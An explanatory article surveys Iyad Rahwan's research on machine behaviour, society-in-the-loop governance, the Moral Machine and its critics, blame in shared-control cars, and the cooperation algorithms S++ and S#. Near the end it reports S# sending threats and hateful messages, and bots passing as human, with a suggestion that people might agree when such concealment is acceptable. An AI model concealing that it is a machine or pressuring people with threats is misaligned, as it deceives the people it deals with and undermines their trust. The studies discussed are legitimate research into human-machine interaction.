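# Iyad Rahwan on machine behaviour, the Moral Machine and containing superintelligence

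## Who is Iyad Rahwan, and what does he mean by machine behaviour?

Iyad Rahwan is a computer scientist who studies artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by observing what AI systems do and how people respond to them. He works in Berlin, where he directs the Center for Humans and Machines, a part of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. His best-known project is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about the choices self-driving cars should make in unavoidable accidents. He also co-authored a proof that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. He calls the wider programme machine behaviour, meaning the study of AI systems through their observable actions and social effects, with the methods of the behavioural sciences. He did nearly all of this work with co-authors, who often include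 the psychologists Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon and the computer scientist Manuel Cebrian.

### Career

Rahwan earned his doctorate at the University of Melbourne in 2005 and then taught at the British University in Dubai and the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi, according to the CV on the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Iyad Rahwan* page. His early research was on multi-agent systems, in which programs with different goals bargain or coordinate, and on computational argumentation, which models how arguments attack and defend one another and which ones stand as a result. He combined the two in work on negotiation between software agents that exchange reasons as well as offers. When one agent refuses an offer, the agents can use those reasons to look for another way to meet the same need.

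He then turned to studying crowds of people. In 2009 the US defence research agency DARPA put up ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to find them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did it in under nine hours. It promised $2,000 to whoever found a balloon, $1,000 to the person who had recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter and so on, for a total of at most $4,000 per balloon. Recruiting a friend therefore cost searchers nothing and could earn them money. Rahwan co-authored the 2011 analysis of the win. In 2012 he belonged to the team that won the Tag Challenge, which gave teams twelve hours to find five volunteers in five cities using their mug shots. His team found three.

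Rahwan joined MIT in 2015 and led a group there called Scalable Cooperation until June 2020, according to a short biography from MIT. By then he had already taken charge of the new centre in Berlin. In *New Director* (2019), the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of his appointment, he said that people should negotiate the rules for using algorithms, and spoke of "a new social contract" for the digital age. In October 2025 he won an international award for research on complex systems for his work on how people and AI interact, according to the institute's *Lagrange Prize* (2025). He was still running the centre in 2026.

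### Studying machines as biologists study animals

Nine days after the Berlin announcement, *Nature* published the programme's founding text, *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019). It had 23 authors, including a specialist in animal groups, an anthropologist, economists, and researchers at Microsoft, Facebook and Google. They proposed treating AI systems "as a class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology", where "AI" covers anything from a simple pricing rule to a self-driving car.

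Their complaint was that the people who studied these systems were mostly the people who had built them. Builders ask whether a system does its job, and they answer with benchmarks: how many faces it recognises, how many opponents it beats. Few of them have any training in experimental design, in sampling, or in drawing causal conclusions from data that nobody collected in an experiment. Yet a question such as whether a parole algorithm treats racial groups differently, or whether competing shops' pricing programs end up colluding, needs exactly those skills. (The authors conceded the converse too: behavioural scientists often cannot judge whether an AI technique suits its task.)

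Companies also keep their code and training data secret, so outsiders can often see only what goes into a system and what comes out. Even seeing the code may not help much, because a learned system's behaviour also depends on its data and surroundings. Biologists are used to studying behaviour with such limits, so Rahwan and colleagues borrowed their framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen held that a full explanation of a behaviour answers four questions, about its mechanism, development, function and evolution.

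Suppose researchers notice that a news site's ranking algorithm keeps placing angry headlines near the top. The question of mechanism is what produces this behaviour now. Perhaps the site scores every article for every reader by a formula like

score = a × P(click) + b × P(share) + c × P(comment),

where each P is an estimated probability and the company chooses the weights a, b and c. If angry headlines attract comments and c is large, angry headlines rise.

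Development is how this algorithm acquired the behaviour. Engineers chose the weights and the type of model, trained the algorithm on records of what earlier readers did, and let it keep learning from new clicks. Readers can only click on what the site shows them, so a slight early tilt towards anger can reinforce itself.

Function means a behaviour's contribution to survival and reproduction in an animal, whereas in a machine it means which consequences keep the behaviour in use, and for whom. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of a site that ranks content to maximise engagement. The ranking may trap readers in filter bubbles, where they mostly meet views they already hold, but it can persist because it is profitable, and a site that does not maximise engagement may lose out to its rivals or close.

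The question of evolution is how ranking algorithms in general came to have this form. Programmers reuse code, datasets and design habits, so an algorithm may depend on clicks today because early successful systems had click data available. The authors admitted that the analogy with biology is loose here. Machines do not inherit traits from two parents, a single software update can change the behaviour of millions of them at once, and patents and privacy law stop some traits from spreading.

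All four answers can be true together, and they suggest different repairs. An engineer can lower the weight on comments in an afternoon. But if the company's income depends on comments, the answer about function gives reason to expect the weight to rise again, and the repair then has to change the incentive. Rahwan and his co-authors thought that by 2019 computer scientists had made real progress on mechanism and development but had paid less attention to function and evolution.

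Researchers can ask the same questions at three scales. They can study a single machine, either by comparing its behaviour across conditions or by giving several machines the same input, such as the same invented reader on five news sites. They can study groups of machines, such as stock-trading programs, which react to one another faster than any person can and whose interactions have contributed to flash crashes, sudden collapses in price that no designer intended. Or they can study people and machines together, as when readers' clicks train an algorithm that then influences what they click on later. Rahwan and colleagues considered this third scale one of the hardest and most important, and called for more studies of such loops outside the laboratory.

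The word "behaviour" can suggest that the machine is to blame for what it does. "Machine behaviour", the 2019 paper, answers that a dog's owner is responsible when it bites, but it is still useful to know when dogs bite. The paper also anticipates the complaint that talk of a machine's behaviour distracts from the data behind it. That complaint has some truth, as a 2018 project from Rahwan's MIT group shows. Pinar Yanardag, Cebrian and Rahwan trained an image-captioning network on captions from an online forum devoted to deaths, and named it Norman after the killer in *Psycho*. They then showed Rorschach inkblots to Norman and to a standard captioning network. Where the standard network described birds on a branch, Norman described a man being electrocuted. An inkblot has no correct caption, so the output mostly reflects what the network saw in training. Norman was a demonstration with a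 deliberately extreme dataset, and its captions are not a measure of how systems in ordinary use behave. The 2019 paper's reply to the complaint is that, since behaviour varies with data, researchers should vary the data and record what changes, as political scientists compare voters under different institutions.

"Machine behaviour" also warned against treating machines too much like people or animals. Rahwan's admirers do not always follow that advice. When he won the Lagrange Prize, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement quoted Alessandro Vespignani, president of the foundation that helps award it, as saying that for Rahwan AI machines "are social organisms".

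A more practical obstacle is that testing a platform with invented users may break its terms of service. In 2019 it was unclear whether researchers who did so risked civil or even criminal penalties in the United States.

### Society-in-the-loop

The measurements were meant to serve a political purpose that Rahwan (2017) had already set out in *Society-in-the-Loop*. Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when a person supervises an automated process. That person catches errors and can be held accountable when things go wrong. This works for a pilot supervising an autopilot, because everyone aboard wants the plane to land safely. It works much less well for an algorithm that filters news for millions of citizens, because they want different things and no single supervisor has the standing to choose for them.

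Rahwan proposed adding a social contract to human-in-the-loop control. In political philosophy, a social contract is the agreement by which people accept an authority's power in return for protection of their rights and some means of holding it to account. He summarised the idea as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL stands for society-in-the-loop and HITL for human-in-the-loop. The public must settle how to trade one value against another, such as security against privacy, and who gets the benefits and bears the burdens. For example, if self-driving cars make roads safer, passengers and pedestrians could divide the gain in many ways.

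Getting there takes several steps. People have to state what they expect of an algorithm in terms that engineers can use. Researchers have to estimate the harms to third parties, such as pedestrians. The affected groups then negotiate the trade-offs, and afterwards somebody has to check that the algorithm's behaviour matches what was agreed, which is a task for the study of machine behaviour. Rahwan compared the negotiation to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would prevent accidents but also end driving, so regulators look for a tolerable compromise and adjust it with experience. A self-driving car is harder to regulate this way because thousands of small design choices affect how it distributes risk, and because it may go on learning after regulators have assessed it.

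The first step may be the hardest. Rahwan observed that lawyers and ethicists are good at spotting when a principle is violated but cannot always express it in a form that a programmer can implement, and even "fairness" has many mathematical definitions. Suppose 80 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people. Its error rate would be zero in both groups, but it would approve twice as many people from the first. To approve 60 in each group, it would have to turn away 20 people who would have repaid and lend to 20 who would not. A programmer told only to make the system fair would not know whether to equalize error rates or approval rates.

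Society-in-the-loop is the idea that the public should decide which values govern technology, with surveys and crowdsourcing as ways of finding out what people think (the Moral Machine had by then collected over 30 million decisions). On its own, it offers no rule for turning conflicting answers into a single specification. Technology also changes the values that are supposed to govern it, so a contract based on them would need regular renegotiation. Rahwan's example was privacy, where smartphones changed what people will accept.

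### Experiments on technologies that do not exist yet

Nobody can observe a machine before someone builds it, and by the time its effects are visible, companies, laws and habits have formed around the technology and are hard to change. In 1980 the technology scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma, in which a society has most power over a technology when it knows least about its effects. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes getting around it by experiment. Researchers simulate a future technology, assign participants at random to different versions of that future, and measure what they think and do. The name reflects the aim of doing by scientific experiment what science-fiction writers do in stories. The paper quotes an old remark that a good science-fiction story should predict the traffic jam rather than the automobile. Rahwan used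 the same image in the title of an interview for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Spotlight 2026* (2026): "We need to anticipate the traffic jams of AI before they happen".

The three authors openly described what can go wrong. Participants may fail to imagine how they would really behave, since people predict their own feelings badly even in familiar situations. Researchers may picture the wrong technology, as they did some twenty years ago when surveys asked people about nanotechnology that would enhance the mind. Society may also change in the meantime, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

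Researchers can address the problem of imagination with a better simulation. A written description leaves participants to fill in the gaps, perhaps from films they have seen. Pictures, mock apps and virtual reality leave fewer gaps. In one study of obedience to a robot boss, the robot blinked and moved its neck by itself while experimenters watched through cameras and secretly controlled its decisions. But with more realism, participants may simply play along with the experimenter's vision of the future.

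No simulation can correct a wrong guess about the technology or about society, so Rahwan and colleagues could only advise choosing topics cautiously. They suggested studying technologies that already exist at least as small prototypes (level 4 on NASA's nine-level readiness scale), effects that appear within the span of an experiment, and changes of moderate size. They recognised that AI as a whole does not meet the last condition, and recommended studying narrower applications such as automated medical triage.

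That advice is sensible, but it makes the method somewhat less appealing, because researchers who follow it will avoid the transformations people most want to foresee. The evidence for the method is also incomplete. Rahwan and his colleagues use their own research on self-driving cars as their main case study. They credit it with informing public debate, policy recommendations and legislation, and note that driverless taxis were running in San Francisco by 2024. But they do not compare what participants said they would do with what passengers and buyers later did, which is the only way to show that the forecasts were any good.

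### Uptake and objections

The term "machine behaviour" is now used broadly. The centre in Berlin presents it as a guiding idea in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, and the list of papers in *Machine Behavior*, on Rahwan's own website, even includes the containment proof, which is pure mathematics. Other researchers have made the core idea more precise. *AI Behavioral Science*, a November 2026 draft with authors at sixteen institutions, cites the 2019 paper as a prominent forerunner and adds tools it lacked, mainly from economics. It also covers the use of AI to study people, which the 2019 paper did not.

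One of these tools is revealed preference, which means working out from someone's choices what they act as if they want. Suppose an AI model can give up one token so that a partner receives k tokens, and it acts as if it puts a weight w on the partner's tokens and 1 − w on its own. It should then give whenever wk is greater than 1 − w. If it gives when k is 3 and refuses when k is 2, w lies between a quarter and a third. This range summarises the model's behaviour and yields predictions for other games that researchers can test.

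Those predictions may fail. *AI Behavioral Science* stresses that an objective inferred in this way holds only for the contexts and prompts that the researchers tried, and whether it carries over to others is an open empirical question. Economists have the same difficulty with people, but AI adds further difficulties because a model can answer two paraphrases of one question differently, and its developer may replace it between tests. Tinbergen's gulls were the same species from one year to the next, whereas a behavioural profile of a commercial AI system can go out of date with the next release. The programme therefore has to include repeated testing, which still gives limited assurance about situations unlike those tested.

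Sociologists have taken up the programme and raised a different objection. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) agree that researchers should observe and measure what machines do, but argue that an algorithm's properties do not by themselves determine its effects on society. People adopt a system, resist it or use it in ways its designers never planned, and organisations decide how much authority its output carries. The 2019 paper partly addresses this with its third scale, which is about people and machines together. But most of its examples there concern how the two influence each other's behaviour, and it says little about the rules of the workplaces and institutions where they meet. Yasseri and colleagues also insist on separating what a machine observably does from the intentions people read into it. Both points apply to the news site. A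 researcher with a complete record of the algorithm's rankings would still not know whether an editor is allowed to overrule them, or whether readers take the top story for somebody's considered judgement.

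## What did the Moral Machine measure, and should it guide self-driving cars?

Society-in-the-loop requires finding out what people expect of a machine. Rahwan and his colleagues first tried this with self-driving cars, focusing on an unusual kind of accident in which the car cannot avoid a crash but can still steer, so it can affect who dies. Human drivers in that position have no time to think, whereas engineers have to choose the car's rules in advance.

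### The social dilemma

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) reported six online surveys of US residents recruited in 2015 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian. Approval fell when participants imagined a family member in the car with them, but it stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

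People were reluctant to buy such a car themselves. Participants who had imagined a relative on board rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves. This is a social dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each person is tempted to leave the sacrifice to others.

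Governments sometimes solve such dilemmas by compulsion, such as by requiring children to be vaccinated before they start school. Participants also disliked the idea of legally enforcing the sacrifice. Their average agreement with it was about 40 out of 100, even when the sacrifice would save ten people. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

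Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring self-sacrificing cars could increase deaths overall if it put people off a safer technology. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 900 deaths a year in some country, and the law would prevent another 10. If the law delayed the cars by one year, it would take 90 years to make up the loss. It is less certain that buyers would stay away. The three researchers warned that opinion might shift as the debate went on, and all the answers were choices about hypothetical cases. A passenger in a driverless taxi also has less say over the algorithm than a buyer choosing between two models.

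### How the Moral Machine worked

Ordinary surveys can vary only a few features of an accident at a time, but a dozen features combine into millions of possible accidents. Covering them required far more participants than Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon could pay, so they worked with Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza, who built the website, to design the Moral Machine as an online game that people would want to share. It opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

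A visitor to the Moral Machine site sees two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one picture the car stays on course and in the other it swerves, and each outcome kills a different group of one to five characters. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two pictures, with no other option.

A session consists of 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 consist of two for each of six factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and higher or lower social status. Three more factors vary at random in every dilemma: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

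The researchers then used conjoint analysis, a method that estimates the weight of each feature from many choices between options differing in several features. Since the site sets the other features at random, they balance out over millions of choices. What remains is the average marginal component effect, which is how much one feature changes the probability that people choose an option, averaged over all other features. For age the effect was 0.49. One group always survives, so when young are set against old,

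P(young spared) + P(old spared) = 1

P(young spared) − P(old spared) = 0.49

and therefore visitors spared the young in about 74.5% of these choices and the old in 25.5%.

Visitors could spare the young 74.5% of the time even if only 49% of them favoured the young. If that 49% always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age, sparing the young half the time, the total would be 49% plus 25.5%, or 74.5%. A moderate preference shared by everyone could produce the same figure, so we can't tell from the average effect which pattern is behind it.

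### What people chose

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare people who were crossing legally and people of higher status. They slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and to stay on course, but Awad and colleagues thought these two preferences too weak to matter much for policy. Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any preference.

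Countries differed more. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, described each by its nine effects, and let an algorithm group similar countries together. It produced three clusters:

- a Western one, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern one, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern one, with Latin America, France and some territories with French ties

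The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Compared with the other clusters, Southern countries also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

Some differences between countries followed known features of those countries. The more a country's values differed from those of the United States in a general survey, the more its moral choices differed too (a correlation of 0.49). Visitors from individualistic cultures gave more weight to the number of lives, and those from collectivist cultures gave less weight to youth. People were harder on jaywalkers in richer countries with stronger legal institutions, and favoured high-status characters more in countries with greater economic inequality. Awad and colleagues took these patterns as a sign that the answers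 were more than noise, but did not claim to know what caused them.

The website also had a "Classic" mode with the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle behind the car dilemmas, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone acts. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people to three versions. On average across countries, 81% would divert the trolley to a side track where it kills one worker. When the side track loops back towards the five and the one worker's body stops the trolley, 72% would still divert it. Only 51% would push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. The three versions ranked in the same order in all 42 countries, which suggests that the ranking comes from some basic feature of human thinking.

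The levels varied, however, and people endorsed sacrifice more in countries where it is easy to form new relationships (correlations between 0.56 and 0.67). The five authors suggested that this is because people distrust those who would sacrifice one person to save five, and losing a friend matters more where friends are hard to replace. Rahwan told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

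All these respondents were volunteers who had found a popular website. In the trolley study, about a third were young, college-educated men. A huge sample does not correct for this self-selection. The standard error of the age effect is only 0.0008, but it covers only random variation among the people who played. If people who enjoy such games think differently from people who don't, more players only give a more exact estimate of what players think. The 2018 paper acknowledged that its data should not be the final word on what societies prefer, and expressed hope that governments would hold their own consultations. Its dilemmas were also simpler than any real crash, since it was certain who everyone was and who would die.

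### Do people want cars to treat lives equally?

In 2017 a German ethics commission issued what Awad and colleagues called the only official guidelines so far on such choices. The commission and the Moral Machine's respondents agreed that human life comes before animal life. The commission left open the possibility of sacrificing a few people to save many, which respondents strongly favoured. But it prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age, while respondents preferred to spare the young. Awad and colleagues said that a government refusing special protection to children would have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car sacrificed some, but they did not conclude that Germany should change its rule.

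The public may not disagree with the German rule. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, pointed out that visitors to the Moral Machine could not ask for equal treatment, because they had to choose a victim in every dilemma. The two psychologists surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, with quotas to make the samples roughly representative. Half the participants had to say which group a car should save, and 87.7% of them chose women over men. The others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did. About 80% chose equal treatment of children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer on every question except the one about the number of lives.

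(The 87.7% looks odd beside the Moral Machine, where the preference for women was weak. But these participants considered gender alone. A slight leaning that most people share can produce a lopsided vote when nothing else is at stake, and still count for little against the number of lives or the age of the victims.)

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They objected that the first two answers were worded as killing one group to save another, while the third was worded only as treating lives equally. The third could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated a similar objection. In their second study, of 843 Americans, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage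 points on half the questions, so wording does matter. Even so, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status. The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

The reply also argued that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it, and that if millions had done so the age effect would have vanished. But by the arithmetic above, the effect would still have been 0.49 if half the visitors had ignored age and the other half had always spared the young.

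Better evidence came from a part of the website that the 2018 paper had not analysed. After a session, users could adjust nine sliders, one per factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Awad and colleagues reported the settings of 585,531 users who had moved at least one slider. These users still favoured humans, larger numbers, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, staying on course and pedestrians over passengers, the most common setting was equal treatment, which fitted the weak preferences in the dilemmas. The two sets of results clearly differed only on social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the sliders. The researchers conceded that the dilemmas may have picked up a bias that users would not want a car to act on.

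Each slider, however, started at an estimate of the user's preference rather than at the midpoint. The estimate was based on the forced choices the user had just made, and people tend to stay close to a suggested value. For at least one factor, only 190,862 users moved the slider, so about two thirds left it where it was. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked separately at the people who had moved each slider, but those people had seen the suggested value too. Also, the 2018 paper described the sliders as recording how important users thought each factor had been in their own decisions, which is different from asking how a car should behave.

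The result on status is also more convincing because users had to move away from the suggested value to reach equality. Both teams' evidence therefore indicates that most people do not want cars to discriminate by gender, fitness or status. The teams still disagree about age, and neither result settles that question because the sliders favoured the Moral Machine's answer and the survey's wording favoured equality.

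### Informing policy or dictating it

Awad and colleagues wrote in 2018 that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". On this view, policymakers can use the data to anticipate what the public will find hard to accept. But in the same paper they also wrote of deciding as a community what is right and making sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences", which sounds much more like letting public preferences dictate the rules.

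Some of the same researchers had already shown how that could work. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad, Rahwan and colleagues trained a model on 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people, or 14 per person. They wrote that the dataset could serve "not just to understand people, but also to automate decisions".

Their system first describes each possible outcome by a list of features, such as the number and ages of the people who survive. It then estimates from each voter's choices a list of weights, β, one for each feature. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

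P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z)),

where β · (x − z) is the difference between the two outcomes' weighted scores and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts it into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%. Suppose a voter's weights are 0.5 for each person saved and an extra 0.3 if that person is a child. Saving two adults scores 1.0 and saving one child scores 0.8. The difference is 0.2, and the model predicts that the voter will choose the two adults about 58% of the time.

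Next, the system merges all the voters' weights into a single list, because a car cannot run a million models in an emergency. When a dilemma arises, it simulates an election among the available outcomes. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their model, the highest-scoring outcome is a winner under many common voting rules, so the car only has to compute a few scores. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) studied the same method with different definitions of when one outcome dominates another in the voters' rankings, and again found that many well-known voting rules select the most dominating outcome. It left open whether voters could manipulate the result by answering insincerely.

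The agreement among voting rules depends on summarising society with one list of weights. If half of a society would always spare the young and the other half would always spare the old, its weights would look much like those of a society in which nobody cared about age. The model also learns from forced choices, including the ones about social status that Awad and colleagues later thought users would not want a car to follow. Its designers restricted it, though, to cases in which every technical option has failed and the law does not settle the choice.

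The bioethicist Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, accused the project of treating public agreement as a moral licence to program cars to spare some people and condemn others. This is uncharitable to the 2018 paper, which explicitly states that policymakers need not follow the public. The accusation is fairer to the voting model, in which the majority's view decides who dies when the law does not settle the question.

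LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, made a related point about measurement. Philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear right answer. They vary the details to find out which ones change people's intuitions, and then try to explain why. A car that matches the majority's answers has therefore shown that it agrees with the majority, and nothing about whether it acts ethically. LaCroix allowed that the data would be the right tool for somebody who only wanted to maximise social acceptability, which is close to what Awad and colleagues said they were after. The trouble begins when researchers treat the score as a measure of ethics, and LaCroix thought the voting model had taken a descriptive project in that direction. (LaCroix dated the model to a month after the *Nature* paper. In fact the conference version by Noothigattu and colleagues came out in April 2018, six months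 before it.)

Visitors to the Moral Machine judge one crash at a time, but the philosopher Jaques objected in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". The objection applies even if the results are only used to inform policy. In a single crash, many people would accept a rule that cars should spare children at the expense of the elderly. Jaques asked readers to imagine that rule at work in a supermarket car park, where children could dart about safely while cars swerved into old people to avoid them. The elderly would lose access to public places. A policy of sparing only pedestrians who cross legally would in effect make death the penalty for jaywalking, even though it may seem fair in a single crash.

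The car park example is exaggerated, because the rule would apply only when a car could not stop, and at parking speed it nearly always can. But Awad and colleagues themselves noted that cars will more often distribute risk than choose victims, for example by deciding how much room to leave on each side. Over millions of journeys, even a small preference would expose one group to more danger than another, which a picture of a single crash cannot show. Jaques also argued that thinking about policy brings up options the game leaves out, such as guardrails, better crossings and clearer sightlines, or a random choice in the remaining cases.

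Bigman and Gray's questions are closer to what Jaques had in mind, since they asked how to program cars in general. In a third study, they asked 993 Americans which of two self-driving cars to allow on the road, and 89.9% preferred the one that ignored age, gender and status. A regulator writing a rule should give more weight to that kind of answer. The Moral Machine may be a better guide to how people will feel about a particular crash when they see who died in it, and it supports Rahwan and his colleagues' claim that policymakers should be ready for such reactions. It does not give policymakers good grounds for programming those reactions into cars.

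### Who gets the blame?

In many cars, a person and a machine share control, and courts have to decide who is at fault when such a car kills someone. Awad and Levine (2020), with Rahwan and others, gave participants short stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was steering correctly and the second driver mistakenly intervened and caused the death, participants mostly blamed the second driver, whether human or machine.

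The results changed when both drivers made mistakes, the main driver by failing to avoid the pedestrian and the second by failing to step in. Participants then blamed the machine less than the human. In the first study, with 786 participants, a machine with a human partner received an average of 57.2 for blame and responsibility in the main role and 53.4 in the second role. A machine in the main role received 68 when its partner was another machine. It had made the same mistake in both cases, so the presence of a human had reduced the blame.

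Awad, Levine and their colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with manufacturers. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Rahwan said that regulation from above might be needed to correct the public's reaction. The human received more blame than the machine in all five studies, but the gap was about 17 points in the first two and fewer than 3 in the fifth and largest, which had 2,000 participants. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) also found that people blamed machine drivers more than human ones across situations of varying difficulty. If juries are lenient, it may be only when there is also a human driver to blame.

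## How do machines change the way people cooperate, cheat and learn?

In the studies of blame, people judged machines in stories. Rahwan and his co-authors have also run experiments with real money at stake, in which the machine is a partner in a game, an agent that carries out people's instructions or a model for them to copy.

### Cooperation with an algorithm

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version from *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect for this reason, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

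That changes in a repeated game, where the same two players meet many times without knowing which round will be the last, because each can punish the other later. Suppose A defects in round 2, and B responds by defecting for two rounds before forgiving A:

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
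| 3 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |

A earns 7 points over rounds 2 to 4, but would have earned 9 by cooperating. If B had forgiven A after round 3, A would have earned 6 points over two rounds, the same as from cooperating, so the punishment has to last two rounds to make defection a mistake. The punishment also hurts B, who gets 2 points instead of 9.

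Crandall and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could establish cooperation in many different games, with unfamiliar partners and within a few rounds. They compared 25 existing algorithms on a benchmark of 144 types of two-player game. Only S++ ranked at or near the top on all six measures, in games of 100 rounds and of 50,000.

S++ chooses among 13 strategies. Five stick to a compromise between the players, such as cooperating every time or taking turns to get the better result. Another five offer the same compromises but punish a partner who departs from them, until doing so has left the partner worse off. The other three include a cautious strategy that secures the highest payoff it can guarantee and a simple learner that adapts to the partner.

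To choose, S++ keeps an aspiration level, α, which is the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It considers only strategies that could earn at least α, follows one of them for m rounds, and then adjusts the level:

new α = λᵐ × old α + (1 − λᵐ) × R,

where R is the average payoff in those m rounds and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the level moves. If α is 3, λᵐ is 0.9 and a defecting partner has kept R down to 1, the new level is 2.8. S++ keeps its strategy while the payoffs meet the level and otherwise tries others. As the level falls, it also settles for less.

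This worked well between algorithms but not with people. When S++ played against humans, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, though people did not cooperate reliably with one another either. People usually cooperate more when they can talk, even if the messages cost nothing to send and are not binding. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Crandall and colleagues added it to S++ and named the result S#.

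S# uses its partner's messages to narrow its choice to strategies that fit the partner's latest proposal, provided one of them could reach the aspiration level. If the partner keeps breaking its proposals, S# takes them into account less often. S# also sends messages from a fixed list, based on its current strategy and what has just happened. In B's place, it would propose cooperation and threaten punishment before round 1, praise A afterwards, complain about round 2, gloat while punishing A, and then say it forgives A. Because the messages come from the strategy it is following, S# usually does what it announces.

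In the last of three studies with people, 66 volunteers played three games without knowing whether their partner was human. Cheap talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation between two people and between a person and S#. S# did at least as well as the human players. Many participants could not tell it from a person, even though it sent more threats and hateful messages and less praise than people did.

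Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did, or a person paired with S#. Crandall and colleagues attributed this to two human habits. Many people abandoned cooperation that was already working, which nearly always lost them points, and a sizeable number broke their word. They estimated that human pairs without these habits would have done nearly as well as pairs of S#.

### When people know it is a bot

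Participants in the 2018 study did not know what they were playing against. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether this mattered in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, without messages, against either S++ or another person. They told about half the participants the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

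Overall, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. Cooperation between humans declined as the game went on, while bots kept their partners' cooperation steady. But people cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot. When a bot disclosed what it was, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bot's advantage. The prejudice persisted through fifty rounds, and also among a further 190 participants who were told that people do better if they treat the bot as a human.

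A bot cannot ask its partner for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues therefore suggested that people might have to agree in advance on a general policy about when such deception is acceptable. They compared hiding a bot's identity to orchestras auditioning musicians behind a screen, but conceded that hidden bots are ethically harder. One difference is that the jury at an audition knows that the musician's identity is being hidden.

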